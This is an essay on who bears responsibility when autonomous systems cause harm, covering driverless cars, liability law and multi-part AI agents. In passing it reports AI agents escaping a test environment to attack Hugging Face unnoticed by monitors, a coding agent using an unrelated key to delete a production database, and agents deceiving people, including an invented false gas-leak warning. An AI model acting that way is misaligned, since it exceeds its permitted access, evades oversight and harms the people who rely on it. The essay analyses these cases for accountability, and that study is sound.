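Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it can happen without anyone intending it. Regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it, and they need the skill most in a sudden handover. If the plane then crashes, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Elish thinks this helps explain how people judged the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board.

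Elish also applies the idea of a "moral crumple zone" to the Tempe crash, where the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The idea fits this case less well than Three Mile Island, because the reactor operators did their best with bad information, whereas Vasquez, if the investigators are right, was watching television while working. A fair account would still give her some of the blame, so the idea explains how much blame she received better than why she was blamed at all.

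Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before investigators have had time to work. By contrast, when the public heard about the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians escaped blame. In Tempe, however, an inquiry made little difference to who ended up in court. Vasquez's plea came more than three years after the safety board had described Uber's failings in detail. A likely reason is that it is much easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a particular manager is guilty of a poor safety culture.

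### Measuring the human's part

If operators can have a button and little control, it would be useful to measure how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer propose a score between 0 and 1, which they call ResQu. It compares how uncertain the outcome is in general with how uncertain it is once we know what the machine has done:

ResQu = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The score is 0 if the machine's output determines the outcome, leaving nothing for the human to contribute, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine's output.

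For example, suppose a targeting system labels half of the objects it detects as enemy vehicles and half as harmless, and an officer decides whether to fire at each one. Whichever label appears, she goes along with it 95 times in 100. Without the label, we would have no idea whether she was going to fire, so H(Z) is 1 bit. With the label, we can nearly always predict what she will do:

H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

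Her score is therefore 0.29 ÷ 1 = 0.29, even though she makes the final decision on every shot. If she agreed 99 times in 100, her score would be 0.08.

In Douer and Meyer's model, it makes no difference whether the officer has to authorise each shot or can only cancel it. They conclude that a general policy of keeping a human "in the loop" is misleading, because the human may contribute very little. They also warn that the law may still hold her fully responsible.

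A low score is a good reason to look more closely at an arrangement, but a high score isn't a sign of good control. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. An officer who examines every target and agrees with an accurate machine also gets the same score as one who presses "yes" without looking, as long as they agree with it equally often. We would judge them very differently if the machine made a mistake that a careful person would have caught.

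The model has other limits, most of which Douer and Meyer acknowledge. It assumes that the system behaves consistently and that the human knows how reliable the system is, and it leaves out time. It also averages over many decisions, so a court couldn't use it to determine whether Vasquez could have saved Herzberg. The investigators' table of seconds is much more useful for that.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

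Operators often lack time, but a company can have plenty of time and still fail to stop its machines. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, sets out what happened next:

- The break-in reached its height between 11 and 13 July, without OpenAI's knowledge.
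- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data.
- On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity.
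- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it announced this publicly.

OpenAI had the authority to stop its own test, and ending it early would hardly have endangered anyone. It also had days to act, while Vasquez had only seconds. But until 19 July it didn't know there was anything to stop. For three days, Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose models had done it, and OpenAI, which controlled the models, was wondering whether it was a victim itself.

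This ignorance is a weak excuse, because OpenAI decided how closely to monitor its own test. An operator who was never given an alarm can blame whoever designed the control room, but OpenAI was also the designer. The company partly accepted this in its August report, which admitted that with hindsight some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and said it had improved its monitoring. The qualification "with hindsight" matters because a warning is easier to recognise once people know what it was about. Somebody at OpenAI may be to blame for missing the signals if they were obvious at the time. Otherwise, the failure was in how the company had set up its monitoring, and the question is whether a careful company would have done better.

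In either case OpenAI is answerable, and it has done some of what that requires. It told the public that its models were responsible and promised a review with outside advisers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. It later published the results and let two independent research organisations examine a week of the events. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* says that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted more, and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences and for details that others in the industry could study.

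No one person has become publicly associated with the incident, as Vasquez did in Tempe. This may be because OpenAI hadn't asked one person to watch. If it had given a night-shift employee a screen showing every agent in the test and a button to halt them, she would probably have missed the signals too, and she would have been easy to blame.

### Stopping a whole fleet

A company that runs many copies of the same machine can stop them all at once, and nobody has comparable power over human drivers. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from operating on the state's freeways without a human driver. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and that a separate incident in San Francisco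 had involved highway patrol cars. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety, and the ban stays in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second such pause that year.

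A fleet-wide stop usually comes too late for the first accident, since someone has to learn of the problem before acting on it, but it can prevent the next one. When Waymo's cars returned to the freeways after the May incidents, the company had decided to send them and the department had not stopped it. Both knew about the earlier incidents and could have kept the cars off. If a car had hit a road worker in November, neither could have said that it had been unable to prevent the accident, though Waymo might have argued that it had good reason to think its corrections would work.

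Someone with the power to stop a fleet shouldn't always use it. Suppose a company's driverless taxis injured 20 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100. Stopping every taxi whenever a fault appeared could then cause more injuries, if the passengers travelled by ordinary car instead. But an average over all those miles would be little help in judging how the taxis behave in a freeway construction zone. Barring Waymo's cars from freeways while they continued on city streets was a sensible use of that power.

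Waymo is also still testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This brings back the arrangement that failed in Tempe, so a lot depends on how well the company supervises the specialists.

### A legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act tries to make sure that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, can actually stop it. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot signs that it is going wrong, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely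 too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles cover noticing, authority and a safe state, but contain little about time. A system could have an excellent stop button and still act too fast for anyone to press it. Regulators could address this by asking companies to show in a realistic trial that an ordinary operator presses the button soon enough.

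The duty isn't yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act also exempts military systems and leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-safety laws, so it wouldn't apply directly to most of the machines that started the debate about responsibility gaps.

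Still, a duty like this would help keep operators from becoming scapegoats. If a company has to give its operators what they need to stop a machine, an operator who never got it can point to the company's breach. Without such a duty, the company can argue that the operator is responsible because there was a stop button.

### When a stop button closes a gap

The haulage firm's employee monitors the lorry from the mirror accident and a dozen others. Whether she is responsible for the accident depends on why she didn't stop the lorry. Suppose the software had warned her ten seconds early that something was wrong, and she had ignored the warning to finish a game on her phone. There would be no responsibility gap, because she had everything she needed to stop the lorry and it was her job to do so. Now suppose she was dealing with warnings from four other lorries because the firm had cut staff.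 There would still be no gap, but the managers would be to blame. Blaming her would be unjust and would leave the next employee with the same impossible job.

In the accident as first described, the employee had no warning, and the lorry was moving too fast for her to react without one. If the firm could easily have arranged for a warning, it may be to blame for not doing so. But perhaps no warning was possible because the software had classed the road as clear. In that case, the employee's stop button is irrelevant to who is responsible for the woman's injuries.

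Someone still decided to run a lorry that no one can stop in time. Such decisions aren't always wrong. An airbag inflates far faster than anyone could approve it, and few people would want one that needed approval first. But engineers know a great deal about how airbags fail. Whether it was reasonable to trust the lorry in the same way depends on what its makers knew, or should have known, about the mistakes it could make.

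## What could have been foreseen, and how updates change it

The lorry's engineers did not know that a mirror could make an occupied road look empty. Whether this excuses them depends on what they should have known. Nobody could have predicted that a woman would carry a wardrobe mirror across that road that evening. It is much easier to predict that cameras will sometimes misread reflections, since roads are full of shop windows, puddles and polished tankers.

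### The exact event and the kind of harm

Matthias's argument about learning machines assumes that people are responsible only if they could have foreseen the exact event. His elevator company couldn't have predicted the executive's long wait, but it surely knew that some people would wait far too long. That was enough reason to add a rule that any call unanswered for five minutes goes to the front of the queue, whatever the system had learned. The maker of the robot dog could have capped its speed without predicting that it would start galloping. Makers don't need to foresee a particular accident to set such limits, but they can set them only for kinds of failure they have thought of, and the limits may make a machine a little less efficient.

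Negligence law usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords case from Scotland, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The workers couldn't have expected an explosion, but they could have expected a child to get burned by a lamp, and that was enough for liability.

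Whether a kind of harm was foreseeable depends on how we describe it, and we can describe it as broadly or as narrowly as we like. "The lorry might hurt someone" makes every accident foreseeable, while "a wardrobe mirror might hide most of a pedestrian at dusk" makes hardly any foreseeable. Courts have the same trouble. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided a year after *Hughes*, an asbestos-cement lid slid into a vat of molten chemicals. The workers might have expected a splash, but the lid reacted with the liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man standing nearby. Nobody had known that this could happen, and the English Court of Appeal held that the employer wasn't liable, although a splash would have caused burns too.

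A sensible test of foreseeability is whether the description of the risk suggests a precaution. An engineer who knows only that the lorry might hurt someone can do little except keep it off the road, but one who knows that reflections may fool its cameras can test it near mirrors. By this test, the software company could have foreseen the mirror accident. It might still not have been negligent, because engineers can think of thousands of possible failures and can't test for all of them.

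In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents in general. They would use existing research to link an agent's autonomy, complexity and adaptability to categories of foreseeable harm, and to steps a developer could reasonably take. If courts accepted such categories, developers would find it harder to plead ignorance of the harms they cover.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

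Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines four accidents that careful people arguably failed to foresee:

- A self-driving car takes a detour down a street where trees cast striped shadows. The broken light delays its sensors, and it asks the passenger to take over too late to avoid hitting a child.
- A missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory, and the debris contaminates a village's only source of clean drinking water.
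- A research bot helps a seventeen-year-old with an essay on the Holocaust and gives increasingly graphic accounts of experiments on children. The student has flashbacks for weeks.
- A care-home robot that adapts to its users helps a man called Tom to stand up. He expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

The kind of harm is predictable in each case, even though the chain of events is hard to predict. Changing light is an obvious problem for a car's sensors, and explosions scatter debris. The bot's developers had already taken care to keep out racist and sexist language, so they knew it might show a teenager something upsetting. Excessive force is the first thing to worry about with a robot that lifts frail people, and its designers could have limited the force without thinking about lawnmowers.

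Porter accepts that the people involved sometimes lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires, but denies that this creates a gap. On this account, the harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task to a machine, so we can judge them for it. They include whoever hands over the task where the machine is used, such as the care-home manager, and those who designed and approved the machine for that purpose. They are also to blame if they were negligent, and can be to blame if they considered only how likely and how severe the harm was and ignored other moral values, or if their purpose didn't justify the risk.

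The condition about purpose is useful because people who did all their tests can still fail it. A care home has a good reason to accept a small risk if it uses lifting robots to spare its staff exhausting work and help its residents, and a worse one if it uses them to get by with one nurse at night. But if the purpose is good and everyone took care, Tom's injury is attributable to several people, none of whom is to blame. Those who believe in responsibility gaps could accept this and call it a gap.

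Porter also co-wrote an earlier paper, *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), which explains why designers can't list every situation a machine will meet. City streets are too varied, and they will change as people get used to driverless cars. Learned software can also be erratic. It might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian, and in the next video frame, which looks the same to us, a 26% probability that it is a human and 67% that it is a road sign.

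An engineer who knows all this knows there will be surprises. She can't predict them, but she can restrict the car to streets it has good maps of, add a different type of sensor, and make sure she hears about odd behaviour quickly.

Sometimes even the kind of harm is unexpected. This is more likely with software agents than with lorries, because a lorry mostly does harm by hitting things, while an agent can do much of what a person can do with a computer. Suppose the holiday-letting company's agent discovers that it can give the cleaners more time by sending guests a false warning about a gas leak, so that they leave early. A guest rushes out and breaks his ankle on the stairs. In 2015, a developer could have said that nobody expects booking software to lie. That excuse is no longer available, because developers now know that agents sometimes deceive people to complete a task. Likewise, after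 the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer can say that nobody imagined an agent attacking another company during a test. But when a kind of harm occurs for the first time, there may be no one who should have foreseen it, and Matthias's argument then has force.

### How an update works

If a maker can change its machines after release, it also has to act on what it learns later. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis started driving past stopped school buses. The company described its response in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

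On 22 September, a Waymo taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events, identified the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release it before the next regular update. After testing it, Waymo updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Within eight weeks of the first known event, all 3,067 cars had the correction, whereas a lesson learned by one human driver doesn't change how others drive.

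The fault had itself come from an August update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Combined with an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses, this change could make the software classify a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the taxi would drive on. This combination would have been hard to foresee. But programmers know that changing one part of a program can break another, and stopping for school buses is an obvious thing to retest. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

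It is unclear how well the correction worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin school district reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November about software updates. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Nearly a year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre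 une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

To judge the five later violations in Austin, we would need to know which software each taxi was running. A taxi that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the old version. In that case the correction might have been sound, and Waymo's only mistake was to reassure the district too early. If the taxi had the new version, the correction had failed, and Waymo had less reason to refuse the district's request. Waymo records which software is on each vehicle, and used these records to identify the cars the recall covered. Without such records, a maker could blame any failure on a version it had already replaced.

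### Learning in use and learning between releases

The school-bus fault appeared in Waymo's cars with one dated release and, by Waymo's account, went away with another. We would expect this if the cars' software stays fixed between releases. If each car kept learning by itself, as Matthias's elevators do, faults would be more likely to develop separately in each car.

| | Learns in use | Fixed between releases |
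|---|---|---|
| Examples | Matthias's elevators, Porter's care-home robot | Waymo's taxis, the language models behind most software agents |
| Tests before release | Become outdated as the machine changes | Still apply to that version |
| Copies of the machine | Gradually become different | Have the same faults |
| Investigating a failure | Engineers may not be able to recreate the machine's earlier state | Engineers can run the same version again |
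| Deciding on a change | The machine changes without anyone approving it | Someone at the company approves each release |

The approval matters most for blame. A company that trains a new version and then freezes it still has to decide whether to release it, although Matthias thought that learning machines take decisions away from their makers. The person who decides can look at test results first, and we can ask what they showed. A frozen model can still surprise her in a situation that no test covered, as with the mirror. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses its words partly at random, but she can repeat the question a thousand times before release and count the bad answers.

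Agents that keep memories are harder to classify. The model stays the same, but the agent writes notes about its work and reads them later. Suppose that in October a caretaker tells the heating agent that the thermometer in flat 12 reads too low, and the agent makes a note to ignore its readings. An electrician replaces the thermometer in November, but nobody tells the agent. In January the new thermometer correctly shows that the flat is freezing, the agent ignores it, and a pipe bursts. The developer tested the model thoroughly, but its tests could not have included this note.

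This is partly the situation Matthias described, since the agent changed after its developer had finished building it. But unlike a table of weights, the note is in plain English. The letting company could have read it, and the developer could have made the agent check old notes before relying on them. With memories, some of the knowledge needed to foresee harm therefore lies with the user rather than the developer, and the user can be at fault for never reading them. Memories also make it harder to keep good records, because an investigator trying to find out why the pipe burst needs the agent's notes as they were that night, as well as the version of the model.

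Matthias's description may fit more machines in future. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats continual learning as a research topic in its own right. Robots that learn this way turn experience after deployment into lasting abilities. A maker that sold them would be giving up the approval step and would need a good reason to do so.

### Driving with a known fault

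Suppose a company's driverless cars cover 2 million miles a day and have a software fault that causes one crash every 20 million miles, or one every ten days on average. On day 15 the engineers understand the fault, and on day 45 corrected software reaches every car.

By day 15 the cars have driven 30 million miles, so we would expect 1.5 crashes. The company may have a good excuse for these, if it had tested carefully and looked into the first reports promptly. Over the next 30 days the cars drive another 60 million miles:

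60 million ÷ 20 million = 3 expected crashes

The company doesn't know where or when crashes will happen, but it can expect about three crashes of a known kind over the 30 days. If the crashes are independent, the chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5%. By keeping the cars on the road, the company has chosen to accept the expected crashes.

The choice may still be defensible if the passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers who crash more often. But the company can often do something less drastic than taking every car off the road. Suppose the engineers find that the fault occurs only on wet roads at night, which make up 4% of the miles. Then all three crashes will happen within 2.4 million miles, a rate of one per 800,000 miles. If human drivers have one such crash every 4 million miles in the same conditions, they would have 0.6 crashes over that distance. By parking its cars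 on wet nights, the company would prevent about 2.4 crashes and lose 4% of its business.

The company could also release the correction on day 25 instead of day 45, which would prevent two crashes. But suppose that skipping tests to do this created a 30% chance of a new fault, which would cause a crash a day for ten days before the company could undo the update. The expected number of additional crashes would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, more than the two prevented. A month's delay therefore doesn't prove carelessness, especially if the company restricts its cars in the meantime.

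### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo had to make this kind of choice in 2026, when its taxis kept entering closed freeway lanes. This account uses Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for events up to June, and Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, for the later incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, taxis drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
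| 18 May | Seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | There are eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | There are three more |
| 11 November | California bars the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo then stops using freeways nationwide |
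| 19 November | Waymo files a recall without having a fix |

A software recall is a formal notice to the regulator and doesn't require the cars to go to a garage. Waymo told the regulator that the June update would help its cars recognise construction zones, give these zones more weight than other hazards, and slow down if they might be in one. This was a reasonable basis for returning to the freeways. But the October incidents were a reason to doubt that the update had solved the problem. The exact circumstances may have been new, but Waymo had known since April that its cars could drive into closed freeway lanes.

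How much this counts against Waymo depends partly on when its staff realised that the October incidents formed a pattern. If they realised this after the second one, they kept using freeways for weeks with a known fault. If they realised it only in November, the question is why they took so long to recognise a problem they had dealt with twice that year. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

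Waymo is staying off freeways while it works on a fix, much as the company in the example could have kept its cars parked on wet nights. Rivers compares this with a May recall of 3,791 vehicles. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the vehicles' software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, for a fault it had already fixed. A taxi had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company finished updating the cars on 6 November. Few engineers would have predicted that exact sequence, but cars and people often block a camera's view, so a careful team would ask what a taxi should do when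 it loses sight of someone directing it.

### The EU's new product law

The European Union has rewritten its law on defective products, partly because manufacturers can now change a product after selling it. Directive 2024/2853 (*liability for defective products*, 2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

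Software counts as a product, whether it is on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A company that makes a product only for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which would include a taxi firm that writes its own driving software.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under the Directive, however, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer therefore remains liable for defects that its updates or learning software introduce later. If an update like Waymo's in August 2025 led to a child's injury in Europe, the company couldn't defend itself by saying the cars were safe when they went on the road.

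This control also affects what the manufacturer should have known. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Its own knowledge is irrelevant. "At the time" now covers the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose that nobody could have discovered the mirror problem when the lorry went on sale, but a university laboratory published it a year later. If the lorry then hit someone, a software company that could still send updates couldn't defend itself by showing that the problem was undiscoverable at the time of sale. The Directive also lets member states abolish this defence for particular types of product.

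The European Union says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour", as the machines that worried Matthias can, should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The parents of the child injured by the robot dog could therefore claim compensation without showing that anyone should have expected it to gallop, but their claim would not show that anyone was to blame. Nor can the manufacturer avoid liability by warning of every conceivable side effect. Sparrow, by contrast, thought that programmers who warn an army about a weapon's limits pass the responsibility on to whoever uses it.

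Some updates change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one. Unless safety rules set a different threshold, this happens when a change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. An AI system's continued learning can have the same effect. Anyone else who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the modified product.

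Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the Directive makes this easier. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court should presume a defect or a causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works. A court should also presume a defect if the product couldn't record its operation as the law required, which gives companies a reason to keep the kind of records that would settle the Austin cases. But a recall doesn't create a presumption of a defect, and an update doesn't in itself show that the previous version was defective. Otherwise a company might hesitate to correct a fault for fear of lawsuits.

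The Directive compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover property they use exclusively for work. The bookseller whose stock was ruined by the burst pipe could not recover her £40,000 under it, even if her shop were in Berlin, and would have to rely on other laws. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the Directive applies only to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national laws. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products. But since a substantially modified product counts as new, a big enough update in 2027 could apparently bring a car from 2025 under the new rules.

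### Copies that the maker can't fix

Waymo owns all its taxis, so its customers can't refuse an update, but the owner of a private car may be able to. Suppose she postpones an update for three months because the last one drained her battery, and the car then hits a cyclist because of a fault the update would have corrected. If the company had warned her on screen that the car might fail to detect cyclists, she is to blame for using it anyway. But if the company described the update only as "bug fixes and improvements", she had little reason to worry, and the company is more to blame because it knew about the danger and didn't tell her. It could also have switched off self-driving until she installed the update.

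Under European Union rules, her refusal would matter most if she were the one injured, because a court can reduce an injured person's compensation if they negligently failed to install an update. If the car already had the fault when the company sold it, the cyclist could apparently still recover full compensation from the company, since another person's omission doesn't reduce its liability. But the company wouldn't be liable if the only defect was the lack of a security update that it had supplied and the owner hadn't installed.

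Some manufacturers stop supporting their products while people are still using them. The Directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to supply updates, but it makes them liable for harm if a product becomes unsafe because they failed to supply a necessary security update. This liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. A company that ends support to save money, knowing of a dangerous fault, is more blameworthy than the company that drove on between day 15 and day 45, because it doesn't intend to fix the fault. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody left to send an update or pay compensation. The Directive allows member states to set up funds for such victims but doesn't require it.

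A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers. If it later discovers that the model can be tricked into revealing passwords, it can only publish a corrected version and a warning. It can therefore do much less than Waymo to prevent harm with what it learns after release. This makes what it knows before release more important, so it should test the model more thoroughly than a developer that can correct its mistakes later.

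The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and sells it, the company, not the original author, is liable for defects in the software. That gives the company a reason to test what it downloads, though it may know much less about the software than its author does.

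## Who is responsible when a system is built from many parts

A company that puts someone else's software into its product may not know how that software behaves, and the software's developer may never have heard of the product. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. One was "many hands", the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed.

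*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) explains that the problem occurs at four levels. In a company, no one person makes every decision about a program. Different teams write different pieces, often around code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs and may also depend on hardware. If a driverless lorry brakes late, the fault could be in the code, the brakes or the connection between them, and each may have come from a different company.

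Machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group may choose the data, another may train the model, and a third may monitor it in use, so a bias introduced early can grow later. Developers also rely on toolkits, which are collections of ready-made software and trained models that they can combine in many ways. A large company might release a general language model that a small one adapts to screen job applicants, a use for which nobody tested the original. Many people also contributed to the original model, so the problem of assigning responsibility arises there too.

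Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms from systems built from many parts as "an addressable technical challenge". This seems right if somebody was at fault, but tracing a harm won't find anyone at fault if everyone did their own job properly.

### The layers of one agent

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its main database and backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent deleted them after misinterpreting a routine task, causing a 30-hour outage. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It searched PocketOS's files instead of asking for help, found a digital key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume.

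| Layer | In this case | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Anthropic | A model that went ahead without asking |
| Agent framework | Cursor | The software that let the model search files and send commands |
| Outside tool | Railway, a cloud company | A service that deleted the data and backups together |
| Deploying company | PocketOS | A powerful key in a file the agent could read |
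| User | Whoever set the task | A routine request |

Many systems also include other agents, but the reports don't mention any in this case. According to an account on the website Bubbles, PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed the deletion of live data without a confirmation step. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* cautions that some details came from the chatbot itself, and adds that the data was eventually recovered.

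PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" at the AI and cloud companies, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Each company could blame another. PocketOS could say it didn't know what the key could do, Railway could say the request came with a valid key, and the AI companies could say PocketOS shouldn't have left the key unsecured. None of these is a complete excuse. A cloud company can foresee that customers will misplace keys, and customers can foresee that they may need a recent backup stored elsewhere. The case looks more like Kiener's abundance of responsible people than a responsibility gap.

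### When every part works as described

Suppose the holiday-letting company assembles its heating agent from products that all do what their manuals describe:

- A weather service supplies forecasts. If it loses its data connection, it repeats the last forecast along with the time it was made.
- An agent framework passes information to the model. To keep messages short, it passes on only the number requested.
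- A language model follows the company's instruction to turn off the heating in an empty flat when the forecast is above 5°C.
- A booking agent tells the model which flats are empty.

On a Monday in January, a weather service forecasts 8°C and then loses its connection. On Thursday it repeats Monday's forecast, with Monday's date. The framework drops the date, so the model receives only "8°C" and turns off the heating in an empty flat. The real temperature is −6°C, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the books downstairs.

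Every supplier can show that its product met its specification, and testing each product separately would have found nothing wrong. But the party that joined them together, the *integrator*, created a new risk. Here the integrator is the letting company, but if the company had bought the agent ready-made, the integrator would be the seller. The integrator has a duty to check the combined system because nobody else is in a position to do so. It could have disconnected the weather service for a day to see what the agent did. EU product law already reflects part of this idea by making a company that sells a finished product liable for defects in the free software inside it.

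If the letting company ran no such test, it was negligent, and there is no responsibility gap. If it tested the agent thoroughly but overlooked the possibility of a lost connection, it has a better excuse, like the engineers who didn't think of mirrors. The suppliers also bear some responsibility. The framework's makers could have expected that a missing date would sometimes matter, and should at least have warned their customers.

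An integrator is harder to identify if the agent finds its own tools. Suppose it picks the weather service from an online directory on the night of the frost. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses how US law might treat a similar case, in which an agent delegates work to other agents. Whoever deploys the original agent may be liable for negligent selection if they chose it carelessly. Once that agent starts choosing other agents, they are more likely to be liable for negligent supervision. On this approach, the letting company can't defend itself by saying it never chose the weather service. The company can't test every combination of tools in advance, but it can restrict the agent to an approved list.

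### How much each part contributed

People who share in causing a harm often say that it would have happened anyway. Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards, each from a different maker, and it leaks if two or more fail. If all three fail, each maker can truthfully say that its own failure made no difference, because the other two would still have caused the leak. Accepting that excuse from all three would mean that nobody caused the leak.

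Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, answer this by measuring how close each part came to making the difference. A part's degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that part makes the difference. A part that isn't a cause at all scores 0. In the plant, repairing one other safeguard would make each remaining failure decisive, so k is 1 and each failure scores 1/2. If only two safeguards had failed, repairing either one would have prevented the leak, so k would be 0 and each failure would score 1.

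Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the result. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

Spreading the causes over several companies doesn't by itself make responsibility vanish, because the scores needn't add up to 1. They add up to 1½ when three safeguards fail and to 2 when two fail. In the heating example, the flood would not have happened if the weather service had reported an error instead of repeating an old forecast, or if the model had received the date and rejected the forecast. The old forecast and the missing date therefore each score 1.

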